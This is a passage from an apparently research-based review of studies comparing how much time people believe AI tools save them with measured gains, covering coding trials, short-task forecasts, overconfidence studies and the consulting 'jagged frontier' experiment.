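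The table gives gains as time changes where possible, so minus means faster.

| Study | People and task | Tool | Perceived gain | Measured gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues (METR) | 16 experienced developers, own projects | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | −20% | +19% | Overestimate |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelance programmers, a small web server | Copilot, mid-2022 | 35% more productive, or about −26% | −56% | Underestimate |
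| Yu and colleagues, three-study series | Separate groups of forecasters and workers, 24 short tasks | Chatbot, reported 2026 | −56% | −8%, not significant | Overestimate |
| Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o experiment | 1,237 US adults, 24 short tasks | GPT-4o, reported 2026 | 68.5 seconds saved | No significant difference | Overestimate |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 24 people, three Python tasks | Copilot, 2022 | 19 preferred Copilot, citing time saved | No significant difference | Probably an overestimate |
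| Butler and colleagues | 106 engineers, everyday work | Copilot, reported 2024 | Rating of usefulness rose from 2.93 to 3.51 | No significant difference in activity | Unclear |

### Programmers who underestimated Copilot

In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly chose 45 to use Copilot. Everyone had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned more, from $20 to $160. The clock ran from when a programmer received the starter code until the program passed all twelve tests. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

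In an exit survey, the Copilot users estimated their productivity gain at 35% on average. Peng and colleagues compare this with their measured figure of 55.8% and conclude that users underestimated the tool. They are probably right, but the 55.8% is a reduction in completion time. Someone who finishes in 71 minutes instead of 161 works 2.26 times as fast, which is a productivity gain of 126%. The users' estimate is therefore much further from the measured gain than the comparison with 55.8% suggests.

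The paper describes the survey question both as one about productivity and as one about how much faster people had finished, so some users may have meant that they saved 35% of the time. A 35% time saving is a multiplier of 1.54x, still well below 2.26x.

The underestimate is less certain than these averages suggest, because the 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%. A 35% productivity gain corresponds to a 26% time saving, which lies inside that interval, so Copilot may have helped about as much as its users believed. The averages also leave out 25 people who didn't finish, 15 in the group without Copilot and 10 in the group with it. If the slowest programmers were the most likely to give up, the true saving was probably larger than 56%.

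Peng and colleagues also showed the programmers without Copilot a one-minute video of the tool and asked how much it would have helped them. Their average answer was also 35%. People who had just used Copilot for more than an hour therefore estimated its effect no better than people who had only seen a demonstration. They may have answered from a general impression of such tools rather than their own experience. METR's developers likewise changed their estimate only slightly during their trial.

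### Forecasts for short tasks

The three-study series by Yu and colleagues used 24 tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist and adding 27 and 56. People could do each task alone in under five minutes. One group forecast how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. A different group did the tasks and was randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
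|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Recorded time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The measured time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, people took 17% longer with AI (70.2 seconds) than without it (60.2 seconds).

An estimate of time saved can be wrong about the time a task takes without AI or the time it takes with AI, and these figures separate the two errors. Forecasters were nearly right about how long people would take alone, but people using AI took twice as long as forecasters expected. The developers in METR's trial could instead have misjudged the time without AI when they looked back.

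Yu and colleagues used separate groups because people tend to do a task faster once they have thought about it. The averages are comparable if the groups are similar, but they can't show whether the people with the highest expectations were the most mistaken, or what people would have estimated after doing the work. Another study in the series suggests that a little experience wouldn't have corrected the forecasts. There, people who had just done two tasks with AI were less likely than others to agree that they could do the next, easy tasks faster alone.

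The GPT-4o experiment had similar results. Forecasters asked about AI expected it to save 68.5 seconds per task, but the 836 people who did the tasks took about as long with it as without it. Yu and colleagues excluded wrong and careless answers, so fast but poor work didn't distort the comparison. AI did save about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On a logic problem, forecasters expected it to save more than two minutes, but people who used it took almost two minutes longer.

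Both sets of results come from the same research group and similar tasks, so they provide little more evidence than a single finding would. They are also a weak guide to skilled work, because writing a prompt can take up most of a one-minute job but may hardly matter in a two-hour one.

### When people report something other than time

Vaithilingam and colleagues had each participant do one of three Python tasks with Copilot and the others with IntelliSense, an older code-completion tool. Participants saved no time with Copilot, according to *It's Weird that It Knows What I Want*, but 19 of the 24 preferred it, and they gave saving time as a reason. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) describes the same result more cautiously, as no significant improvement in completion time. With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate time saving. The participants probably overestimated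 how much Copilot helped, but their stated preferences don't measure the size of the overestimate.

People can also like a tool for reasons unrelated to speed. *Beyond the Commit*, the survey of Copilot users at the bank BNY Mellon, found a correlation of only 0.34 between satisfaction and self-reported time savings among the 2,754 people who answered both questions. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied although they reported saving no more than 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. Researchers therefore can't use satisfaction as a substitute for perceived gain. Because both answers are self-reports, the survey can't show whether anyone misjudged the time they saved.

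In the trial by Butler and colleagues, engineers who were new to Copilot either received it for three weeks or carried on without it. Those who received it came to like AI coding tools more and to agree more strongly that they are useful. The two groups did not differ significantly in their recorded pull requests, code changes or development time.

The trial was too weak to show that people had imagined the benefit. After Butler and colleagues excluded people who broke the rules or didn't complete the surveys, the two randomized groups together had only 64 engineers. The other 42 people in the final sample had used Copilot before the trial and kept using it. For the amount of code changed, Butler and colleagues report a statistical power of 0.06, or about a 6% chance of detecting an effect. Many participants also had little time to code during the three-week trial because of meetings, planning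 and holidays.

Copilot might have been useful even if a large trial had found no change in those records. Several engineers used it in place of web searches, which could spare them some frustration without leading to more pull requests. To know whether these engineers overestimated or underestimated the tool, we would need their belief and a measurement of the same quantity.

*Echoes of AI* (2025) collected task times and perceived productivity scores from the same people, but the scores don't indicate speed. One advanced Java developer spent 134 minutes on a task and had a score of 2.7, while another took three hours and had a score of at least 4.9. The paper's estimate of a 12.6% reduction in time is for people who extended code that someone else had written with AI, so it doesn't measure the gain to the person who used AI. Its credible interval, a range that probably contains the true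 effect, runs from −45% to +33%.

### Is METR's trial the only proper comparison?

In May 2026, METR said it knew of no study except its own that had both survey answers and field-experiment results for the same people on the same metric. No other study in the table contradicts this. Both experiments by Yu and colleagues compared different people, Vaithilingam and colleagues recorded a preference, and Butler and colleagues recorded opinions about usefulness.

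Peng and colleagues come much closer. The same programmers used Copilot and estimated its effect, and by at least one description, the survey question was about speed, which the researchers also measured. Their study falls short mainly because the programmers did a set exercise instead of their normal work, so it wasn't a field experiment. METR's statement therefore holds as worded, but shortening it to a claim that nobody else has compared perceived and measured gains would be wrong.

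Other researchers may have published suitable pairs without drawing attention to them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, the systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, cites six studies that measured task completion time directly and three that asked people to rate it on a scale. Only *Echoes of AI* appears in both groups. But the review lists METR's trial only as a direct measurement, even though the developers also estimated their time savings. It could have missed other pairs in the same way.

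Far more studies record only beliefs. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed the same 95 engineers twice, six months apart. The engineers consistently reported higher productivity, which the questionnaire deliberately left undefined. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company. Of these, 88% reported a gain, and 44 of the 57 put it at 25% or more. These answers could be accurate, but neither study measured output or time, so they can't help establish how far people misjudge AI's effect.

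### Perceived results across the literature

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* offers a broader but rougher comparison. It covers 45 papers, 27 of which study productivity explicitly. Those 27 contain 167 results whose direction is clear enough to classify.

| Type of result | Number | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 90 | 71.1% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
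| Objective | 77 | 54.5% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 1.3% |

Positive results outnumber negative ones by almost 11 to 1 among perceived results and by about 4 to 1 among objective results. However, five of the eight results on how developers assessed the tools themselves were negative, mostly because of inaccurate output.

The difference between perceived and objective results is statistically significant, but *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* treats the test as exploratory because one paper can contribute several related results. The two types of results also cover different outcomes. A perceived result might be how productive people feel, while an objective one might be the number of bugs in their code. Both could be right if AI makes people faster but their code worse.

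The review's classification rules could also explain part of the difference. When a paper gives the proportions of favourable and unfavourable answers, the review uses the most common category unless two are within five percentage points. A survey in which 55% report a benefit and 45% report no change therefore counts as positive. When a paper reports a statistical test, the review classifies the result by statistical significance, so a real gain in a small trial can count as neutral. Statistical tests were positive 53.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for authors' general descriptions of a tendency.

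The counts are consistent with people overestimating gains more often than they underestimate them in software work. They can't show by how much people overestimate, because a result counts as positive whether the gain is 2% or 200%. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), another review of this literature, lists differences between self-reports and independent measurements among six patterns behind the conflicting results.

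### Can a fixed discount correct self-reports?

If people overstated AI's effect by about the same factor everywhere, a manager could correct any survey by multiplying its answer by:

ratio = measured speed multiplier ÷ perceived speed multiplier

People overestimated the gain if the ratio is below 1 and underestimated it if the ratio is above 1. Three of the studies give enough information to calculate the ratio. The others lack a perceived multiplier or a measurement of the same quantity.

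| Study | Perceived | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.67 |
| Peng and colleagues | 1.35x | 2.26x | 1.67 |
| Yu and colleagues, three-study series | 2.29x | 1.09x | 0.48 |

The highest ratio is 3.5 times the lowest. If a team reports that AI has doubled its speed, the true figure would be 1.3x using METR's ratio, 0.95x (a slight slowdown) using the ratio from Yu and colleagues, and 3.3x using the ratio from the Copilot trial.

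Chance variation in the measurements doesn't fully explain the disagreement between the two studies. Across METR's confidence interval for the slowdown, the ratio of believed to measured time ranges from 0.58 to 0.78. Across the interval for Copilot, it ranges from 0.94 to 6.7. These ranges don't overlap, even if the Copilot users meant that they had saved 35% of their time. The calculation treats the average beliefs as exact, so it understates the uncertainty, especially for METR's sixteen developers.

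A discount is useful only if it improves estimates in studies that weren't used to set it. One test is to average the ratios from two of the studies and apply the result to the third. The table uses the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two ratios' product.

| Study to correct | Ratio from the other two | Perceived | After correction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 0.89 | 1.25x | 1.12x | 0.84x |
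| Peng and colleagues | 0.57 | 1.35x | 0.76x | 2.26x |
| Yu and colleagues, three-study series | 1.06 | 2.29x | 2.43x | 1.09x |

The correction slightly improves the estimate for METR's developers but makes the other two worse. A manager who applied it would conclude that Copilot had slowed down programmers who actually finished in less than half the time.

The two programming trials show why a fixed correction factor fails. Participants estimated similar speedups, 1.25x and 1.35x, but the measured multipliers differed by a factor of 2.7. If people give roughly the same estimate whether a tool has slowed them down or more than doubled their speed, multiplying that estimate by a fixed number can't recover the true effect.

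Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases. This fits both results, since the Copilot programmers wrote a small new program and METR's developers maintained large, old ones. But the trials also differed in their tools, participants and dates, and Michels and colleagues found no study designed to test the conjecture. Discounting survey answers separately for each kind of code would require knowing how much AI speeds up each kind, and a manager who knew that would have little need for the survey.

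Discounting the estimated time saved instead of the multiplier doesn't help either. The Copilot users saved about 2.2 times as much time as they thought, if their 35% estimate meant a gain in productivity. In the three-study series, the share of time people saved was about 14% of what forecasters expected. METR's developers believed they had saved time but had lost it, and discounting their estimated saving would only make it smaller, not turn it into a loss.

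How much to discount an estimate also depends on what people are estimating. The forecasters in the three-study series predicted both time and mental effort, with effort rated on a seven-point scale. They expected AI to reduce effort by 0.90 points, and the people who did the tasks rated it 0.62 points lower with AI, 69% of the expected reduction. For the same tasks, the saving in seconds was only 13% of the forecast. Applying the discount for time to estimates of effort would therefore dismiss most of the benefit people reported.

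All three ratios come from programming or short everyday tasks, so they are an even poorer basis for correcting estimates by doctors, lawyers or translators. An employer can instead calculate a ratio for its own staff. It could randomly decide whether people may use AI on each task in a sample, record the times, and then ask them how long the AI-assisted tasks took and how long they would have taken without AI. If staff believe they work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the records show 1.2 times, the ratio is 0.8. It would be a reasonable first correction for similar tasks with the same tools, if the sample is large enough that chance doesn't dominate the result.

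## Why people misjudge the time AI saves

Researchers have suggested many reasons why people misjudge how much time AI saves them, but have tested few of them properly. A full test would record how long people took, ask them afterwards how much time AI had saved, and vary one suspected cause, such as how tiring the work was. Each experiment so far has left out part of this. Some asked people for forecasts instead of estimates afterwards, and others asked them to judge their score on a test instead of their speed.

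### Which of the two times people get wrong

People can misjudge either the time they spend with AI or the time they would have needed alone. The available forecasts don't support the simplest explanation of the perception gap, that people overestimate the time they would need alone. In the GPT-4o experiment on short tasks, Yu and colleagues found that forecasts of the time people would take alone were off by less than three seconds on average, while people using AI took 58 seconds longer than forecast. Some of the errors for working alone cancelled out, since people took 29 seconds longer than forecast on tasks such as summarising an article and 24 seconds less on writing tasks.

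The averages that Becker and colleagues give for METR's 2025 trial imply a similar pattern. If the 246 tasks took two hours on average, and those in the AI-allowed group took 34% longer than the rest, the group averages were about 135 minutes with AI and 101 without. The developers' average forecast was nearly right for the tasks they ended up doing without AI (106 minutes) but far too low for the tasks they did with AI (87 minutes).

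Their post-hoc estimates are harder to explain, because by then the developers had written down how long each task took. If they looked at those times and still believed AI had saved 20%, they must have thought the tasks would have taken far longer without AI than the 116 minutes they had forecast. People might raise their guess this way if they assume that a task that went badly with AI would have gone even worse without it. But the exit survey asked for a single number covering the whole trial, so it can't show whether anyone reasoned like this. The developers may instead have answered from a general impression without consulting their records.

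### Less effort felt as less time

One possible reason people think AI saved them time is that the work felt easy. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, because typing a request and waiting for the answer can feel effortless even when it takes as long as doing the job themselves.

Participants in the GPT-4o experiment rated their effort after each task with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding work feels. AI lowered the average rating by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. It significantly reduced rated effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but significantly shortened only three. Effort ratings correlated only weakly with recorded times (0.26). Participants who pasted in the instructions as their prompt found the work slightly easier than those who wrote their own, but they weren't significantly faster.

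The experiment shows that AI can make work easier without making it quicker. It doesn't show that people mistake ease for speed, because the estimates of time saved came from the forecasters rather than from people who had just done the tasks.

The three-study series by Yu and colleagues gives mixed support to the idea that people judge how long a task will take by how much effort it needs. Forecasters correctly predicted how little effort the tasks would take with AI, and they may have concluded that the tasks would also be quick. But they overestimated the effort of working alone (2.66 points against an actual 2.36) while predicting the time fairly accurately, so they can't have been judging time purely by effort. In another of the three studies, doing two tasks with AI made people more inclined to think AI was faster, without significantly changing their beliefs about effort.

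AI doesn't always make work feel easier. When participants in the series could choose whether to use it, those who did reported slightly more effort than those who worked without it, perhaps because they turned to AI when they found a task hard. The engineers whom Vella and Blincoe surveyed in October 2024 and again in April 2025 kept reporting higher productivity while their ratings of mental load and concentration got worse, which suggests that feeling productive doesn't depend only on work feeling easy. But the survey didn't define "productivity", so some engineers may have been thinking of output instead of speed.

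Yu and colleagues also cite a 1994 study by Liu and Wickens in which mental demands affected people's estimates of time. The study predates AI assistants by decades, so it supports the effort explanation only by analogy. Some of METR's developers found work with AI less tiring, but that doesn't show the lower effort made them think it was faster.

### Waiting, checking and what people remember

People might also forget some of the time they spent. In METR's labelled screen recordings, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI output and 9% reviewing it, or roughly 6 and 13 minutes of a 143-minute task. A developer who forgot both would remember 124 minutes, still slightly more than the 120 minutes the task would have taken without AI. To believe that it took 96 minutes, she would have to forget a third of the time she spent. Developers were also idle somewhat more with AI, but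 forgotten waiting and reviewing can probably explain only part of the gap.

Waiting could matter more with current coding agents, which can run for much longer than the tools in that trial. The minutes spent waiting all count as time on the task if the person watches the screen, but none do if she answers emails while the agent works.

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4o took only about three seconds to answer on the short tasks, so waiting added little time. The forecasters seem to have overlooked the time people spend writing prompts and dealing with the responses. In the three-study series, they expected an AI-assisted task to take 43 seconds in total, but people spent 49 seconds on the prompt alone and another 38 on the response. Much of that prompting was trivial, with 41% of prompts copied straight from the instructions. On the logic problem in the GPT-4o experiment, people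 spent almost two minutes longer on the response than on the prompt, because the model tended to give long answers that were hard to follow.

People may also remember how quickly AI produced a first draft better than they remember checking it. Findings by Vella and Blincoe would fit this explanation. They asked engineers whether they spent more or less time on six familiar tasks, including writing, testing and reviewing code, and 82% said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe propose adding a category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes, and suggest that some of the saved time may go there. An engineer who estimated her time savings from the six familiar tasks alone could overlook this work. But the study didn't time the engineers' work or test what they remembered.

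Striking successes may also be easier to recall than ordinary failures. A developer is likely to remember the afternoon when an agent fixed a bug she had been dreading, and may forget a dozen prompts that each wasted five minutes. When people look back on an experience, they tend to give little weight to how long it lasted. Psychologists call this "duration neglect", and Yu and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on it by Fredrickson and Kahneman. Nobody appears to have tested this on memories of working with AI. Failures can be just as memorable, so the effect could also go the other way. Denicola, one of METR's developers, gave a detailed account of two AI-assisted tasks that each took him more than four hours.

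### Expectations that survive the work

People may keep the opinion of AI they started with, rather than form a new one that effort or selective memory distorts as they work. METR's developers barely changed their estimate during the trial, and in the 2022 Copilot trial, participants who used the tool gave the same average estimate as those who watched a video about it.

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate their accuracy, rather than the time they saved, before and after working with AI. The 246 participants used ChatGPT to help them solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the US Law School Admission Test. Beforehand, they expected to get an average of 16.0 right with AI and 11.6 without it. Afterward, they estimated 16.5 and 11.6. They actually averaged 13.0 with AI, so working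 through the problems did not correct their overestimate.

Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated the benefit of a sham AI system. The system gave no real assistance that could have made the task easier or produced a memorable success, so the overestimate is a purer example of the effect of expectation.

High expectations also seem to be specific to AI. In the GPT-4o experiment, forecasters thought a highly intelligent person would save them about 17 seconds per task, compared with 68.5 seconds for AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that people might lack a vivid idea of what working with AI involves and so imagine it taking less time. If so, frequent users should make smaller errors, but how often people used AI didn't predict how wrong they were. People who disliked having to think expected larger savings.

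Using AI can even strengthen the belief that it saves time. This happened in the three-study series to people who had just done two tasks with AI. They then chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two tasks alone. Yet Yu and colleagues found that people who chose AI for the later tasks took about seven seconds longer. The effect may be short-lived, since the researchers measured it within a single session.

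*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) provides some evidence over a longer period. It followed people's problem-solving over three rounds and reports that the gap between their beliefs and their performance widened as they used AI more, especially on complex problems. This doesn't show that AI use caused the gap to widen, and it concerns the quality of answers rather than time.

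Persistent expectations can explain why people both overestimate and underestimate the time AI saves, whereas less effort and forgotten checking would explain only overestimates. METR's developers and the Copilot programmers reported similar speedups, although AI had slowed down the first group and more than doubled the speed of the second. If both groups mostly repeated what they already believed, the first would overestimate the speedup and the second would underestimate it, as they did. This evidence is indirect, because neither trial tried to change what people expected.

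### Confidence in one's own performance

People who use AI may also be too confident in the result, and if they think the work went well, they may assume it went quickly. The first study by Fernandes and colleagues seemed to support the claim about overconfidence. Participants overestimated their score by about 3.5 points out of 20. In a statistical model, their bias was roughly twice that of 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in earlier research.

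The second study weakens the conclusion. It had its own comparison group and promised participants extra money if they judged their scores accurately.

| Group in the second study | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People with and without AI overestimated their scores by about the same amount. AI raised actual scores by 3.6 points and estimated scores by 3.5 points. People can therefore overestimate how well they did without overestimating how much AI helped.

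But a person judging her own gain from AI has to imagine how she would have done without it. Participants in the first study did this, and their answers imply a gain of 4.9 points. The real gain was about 3.5 points, measured against the people in the earlier research, who averaged 9.5 without AI. The participants overestimated how well they would have done alone, which by itself would make the gain seem smaller, but they overestimated their performance with AI even more.

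In the second study, sessions averaged 25 minutes without AI and 52 minutes with it, partly because people in the AI group had to send at least one prompt for every problem and fill in an extra questionnaire. A participant who thought only about her score would correctly conclude that ChatGPT had helped, but she might never consider how long she had taken. Fernandes and colleagues didn't ask about time saved, so it is a conjecture that overconfidence about quality extends to speed.

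### Why people underestimate

People who use AI every day may get used to it. Someone who started two years ago has no recent memory of working without it, so she may compare this week with last month and conclude that AI makes little difference. She may also forget that she used AI for small tasks, such as looking up a command, that once took her ten minutes.

Some people may compare the tool with an ideal one rather than with working by hand. Suppose a job takes 30 minutes by hand, and AI does it in 12 but makes a mistake that takes another five to fix. The person has saved 13 minutes, but she may remember the tool as slow because the job took five minutes longer than she had hoped.

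Visible errors could also lead people to underestimate the time AI saves, by irritating them. Vella and Blincoe cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which most developers were frustrated by AI solutions that were nearly right. The survey doesn't show that frustrated developers underestimate their savings, and some of them may be correct that fixing such code takes longer than writing it.

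No experiment comparing people's estimates with recorded times supports any of these three explanations. The Copilot programmers are the clearest case of underestimation, but people in the trial who hadn't used the tool gave the same estimate. Low expectations would explain both groups' estimates without irritation or habit.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation makes a prediction that a researcher could test by recording times and asking people for estimates.

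| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from recorded times |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated guess at the time without AI | After a difficult AI-assisted task, people raise their earlier estimate of the time it would take alone | Forecasts of that time were about right; no test of later estimates |
| Less effort felt as less time | If two tools take equally long, people think the easier one is faster | Yu and colleagues measured effort and time, but not the same people's estimates of time saved |
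| Waiting left out | People report smaller savings when told to count the minutes they spend waiting | METR's recordings suggest that the effect is small |
| Draft remembered better than checking | People overestimate more on tasks that need more checking | None |
| Successes recalled more easily | One estimate for a whole month is higher than the average of daily estimates | None |
| Expectation carried over | People told that a tool is fast report larger savings than people told that it is slow | Estimates hardly changed with use in METR's trial, and users and non-users agreed in the Copilot trial |
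| Overconfidence in the result | People who overrate their work most also overrate the time saved most | None; Fernandes and colleagues compared scores |
| Habituation | Estimates rise after a week without AI | None |
| Comparison with an ideal tool | Estimates fall when people first see a flawless demonstration | None |
| Irritation at errors | Estimates are lowest just after a visible mistake | None |

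For METR's developers, all of the proposed causes remain conjectures, including the persistence of their expectations. Several may have been at work together.

### What might correct the error

Recording time spent with AI isn't enough to show how much time it saves, because the record has to be compared with how long similar work takes without AI. The developers in METR's study recorded their time on every task and still misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

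People can check whether AI saves them time by writing down a forecast of how long a task would take without AI, before deciding whether to use it, and then recording how long the task actually takes. METR's developers did this. They forecast that the AI-allowed tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, and the tasks took about 135, or a sixth longer. Compared with their own forecasts, the slowdown was therefore close to the one METR reported. The forecast must come first because a guess made afterwards may depend on how the work went.

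One person has to record many tasks before the figures become useful. Judging from the spread of times in METR's trial, the average over eight tasks could easily be off by 50% in either direction by chance. With 40 tasks, the margin falls to about 20%. A team of five that only needs a team average can reach 40 with eight tasks each. The method also assumes that forecasts are right on average. Someone who habitually expects tasks to take less time than they do will wrongly conclude that AI slows her down. She can check how accurate her forecasts are by doing some of the tasks, chosen at random, without AI.

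It also helps to record when AI was used, because people are poor judges of how often they use it. Yu and colleagues found that people said they would use AI for 33% of the short tasks, but a separate group with a chatbot available used it for 47%. On easy tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The chatbot was just below the answer box, which may have encouraged people to use it, but many workplace programs now put an assistant just as close.

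Attempts to help people judge their own performance better have had little success. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants remained overconfident even when promised money for accuracy. Knowing more about AI didn't help either. Participants who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores slightly more, though the correlation was only about 0.2 and they had rated their own understanding.

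Feedback meant to make people reflect on their performance may not help them judge it more accurately either. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their results on a final test with six scored items. Some had received this kind of feedback, which reduced how much they relied on AI but didn't make their predictions significantly more accurate than those of other groups. All five groups, including one that had no AI, underestimated their scores, by between 0.5 and 0.9 items on average. It therefore isn't safe to assume that people are overconfident, even about test scores.

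Some proposed remedies would change the tool instead. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants in the experiments by Fernandes and colleagues rarely sent more than one prompt per question. The researchers suggest that a chatbot could ask users to explain their reasoning, or require them to send several prompts, so that they notice more of what they don't understand. They haven't tested these ideas, and extra prompts would make each task take longer.

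These experiments gave people feedback or incentives based on their answers. Feedback on time might work better because it directly gives people the comparison they lack. An employer who already records forecasts and durations could test this by showing a random half of the staff their own figures each month, then checking whether that half's next estimates of time saved are closer to the records than the other half's.

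## Judging which tasks AI can do

People usually have to decide whether to use AI on a task before they know how well it will do. The decision is hard because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks just as difficult. Researchers call the uneven boundary between such tasks the jagged frontier.

Users can't tell from a model's average accuracy which tasks it can do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that this can make even a very good model hard to use productively. Suppose a model answers 90 of an accountant's 100 questions correctly. If she knows that its ten mistakes are all about foreign tax, she can answer those questions herself and trust the rest. Otherwise, she has to check all 100 answers or accept ten wrong ones.

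### What a wrong choice costs

Suppose a report takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes with AI, including the time to check it. Someone who wrongly thinks AI can't write the report loses 45 minutes. Someone who wrongly thinks it can loses 15, because she has to start again by hand and spends 75 minutes in total. If p is the probability that AI succeeds, trying it first takes on average:

15 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

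Trying AI first saves time on average if its chance of success is greater than the time an attempt takes divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a task that takes an hour by hand, AI would need to succeed more than 25% of the time if an attempt took 15 minutes, and more than 75% of the time if it took 45 minutes.

The calculation assumes that people notice when AI fails. If they don't, they still save 45 minutes but hand in a faulty report, so even a small chance of failure may be too high.

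### The consulting experiment

Professionals can misjudge which tasks AI can do, even in work they know well, as Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) found in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants at that level. In the study, 385 consultants developed a new product and 373 solved a business case. Everyone first did a similar exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with AI, or with AI after training videos and documents on how to write prompts. The model was GPT-4 as of the end of April 2023. Performance could affect the consultants' annual bonuses.

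The product exercise had 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas for a shoe, dividing the market into customer groups and writing a press release. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had checked beforehand that GPT-4 did such tasks well. The business case asked which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if consultants simply pasted in the material.

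| | No AI | AI | AI with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Product: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Product: time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

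On the product exercise, AI improved speed, quality and completion. On the brand case, consultants with AI finished sooner but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, with an error rate of about 35%, compared with about 15% for the group without AI. They could have ignored the AI, but many trusted its answer.

AI also made wrong answers more convincing. Graders who didn't know the correct answer gave consultants with AI higher ratings for coherence, even among those who had chosen the wrong brand. A manager who judged the recommendations by how well they were argued would conclude that AI had helped with both exercises.

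The experiment included only one case that GPT-4 couldn't solve, and the researchers designed it that way. The result shows that AI can mislead experienced people, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting work. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the consultants expected GPT-4 to handle the case. Some may have been confident that it could, while others may have had doubts but not checked.

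The size of the quality gain on the product exercise depends on who graded the answers. In a working paper with the same title, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported a gain of more than 40%, a figure that later papers often repeat. The 2026 article, which used three graders per answer instead of two, reports a gain of 32%. Shoe design experts who graded all 18 tasks found gains of 36% and 39% for the two AI groups. But when designers rated each shoe idea separately for creativity alone, the gains were 12% and 14%.

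### What training did

Training slightly improved quality on the product exercise. On the brand case, trained consultants did about 11 percentage points worse than those who had AI without training. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so this result is only suggestive.

The working paper offers a possible reason. In the product exercise, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that trained consultants copied and pasted more of GPT-4's output, and that people who copied more scored higher. If trained consultants did the same on the brand case, they would have copied a wrong answer. General training in prompting may therefore make people use AI more without teaching them when to distrust it.

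The working paper also describes two ways of working among consultants who solved the brand case with AI. "Centaurs" divided the work between themselves and the model, while "cyborgs" went back and forth with it throughout. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that both strategies worked better than passive use. But the working paper's researchers found these patterns by looking at consultants who had succeeded. Unless they also know how many unsuccessful consultants worked the same way, they can't tell whether either strategy helped.

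### Weaker and stronger performers

In the product exercise, consultants who had scored below average on the first exercise improved by 43% when they got AI, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%, according to the working paper. This suggests AI narrowed the gap between the two groups. *AI and jobs* points out that the gap didn't narrow on the brand case.

The two percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, which can exaggerate the difference between the groups. Two equally skilled consultants might score 4 and 5 on the first exercise only because one had a bad day and the other a good day. If both then score 5.5 with AI, the first seems to have gained 38% and the second 10%, although AI helped them equally. A fairer test would compare below-average consultants with AI to below-average consultants without it, then do the same for the above-average group. The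 experiment had a group without AI, so its data would allow this comparison.

### Later evidence

GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and later trials have covered similar work but haven't repeated the brand case. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. AI raised their earnings in the experiment by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks, but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with external tools. The gains were still uneven, but AI didn't make people worse off on average on either kind of task. The paper notes that its design may underestimate what current models can do, especially with tools.

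In law, a 2025 study by Schwarcz and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-preview and a specialised legal tool both improved the quality of work on most of the tasks tested. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), which summarises the study, notes that earlier research found smaller quality gains from GPT-4. AI may therefore now be able to do some legal tasks that GPT-4 did poorly, but the studies used different tasks, so they can't establish which ones.

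### How people generalise from one answer

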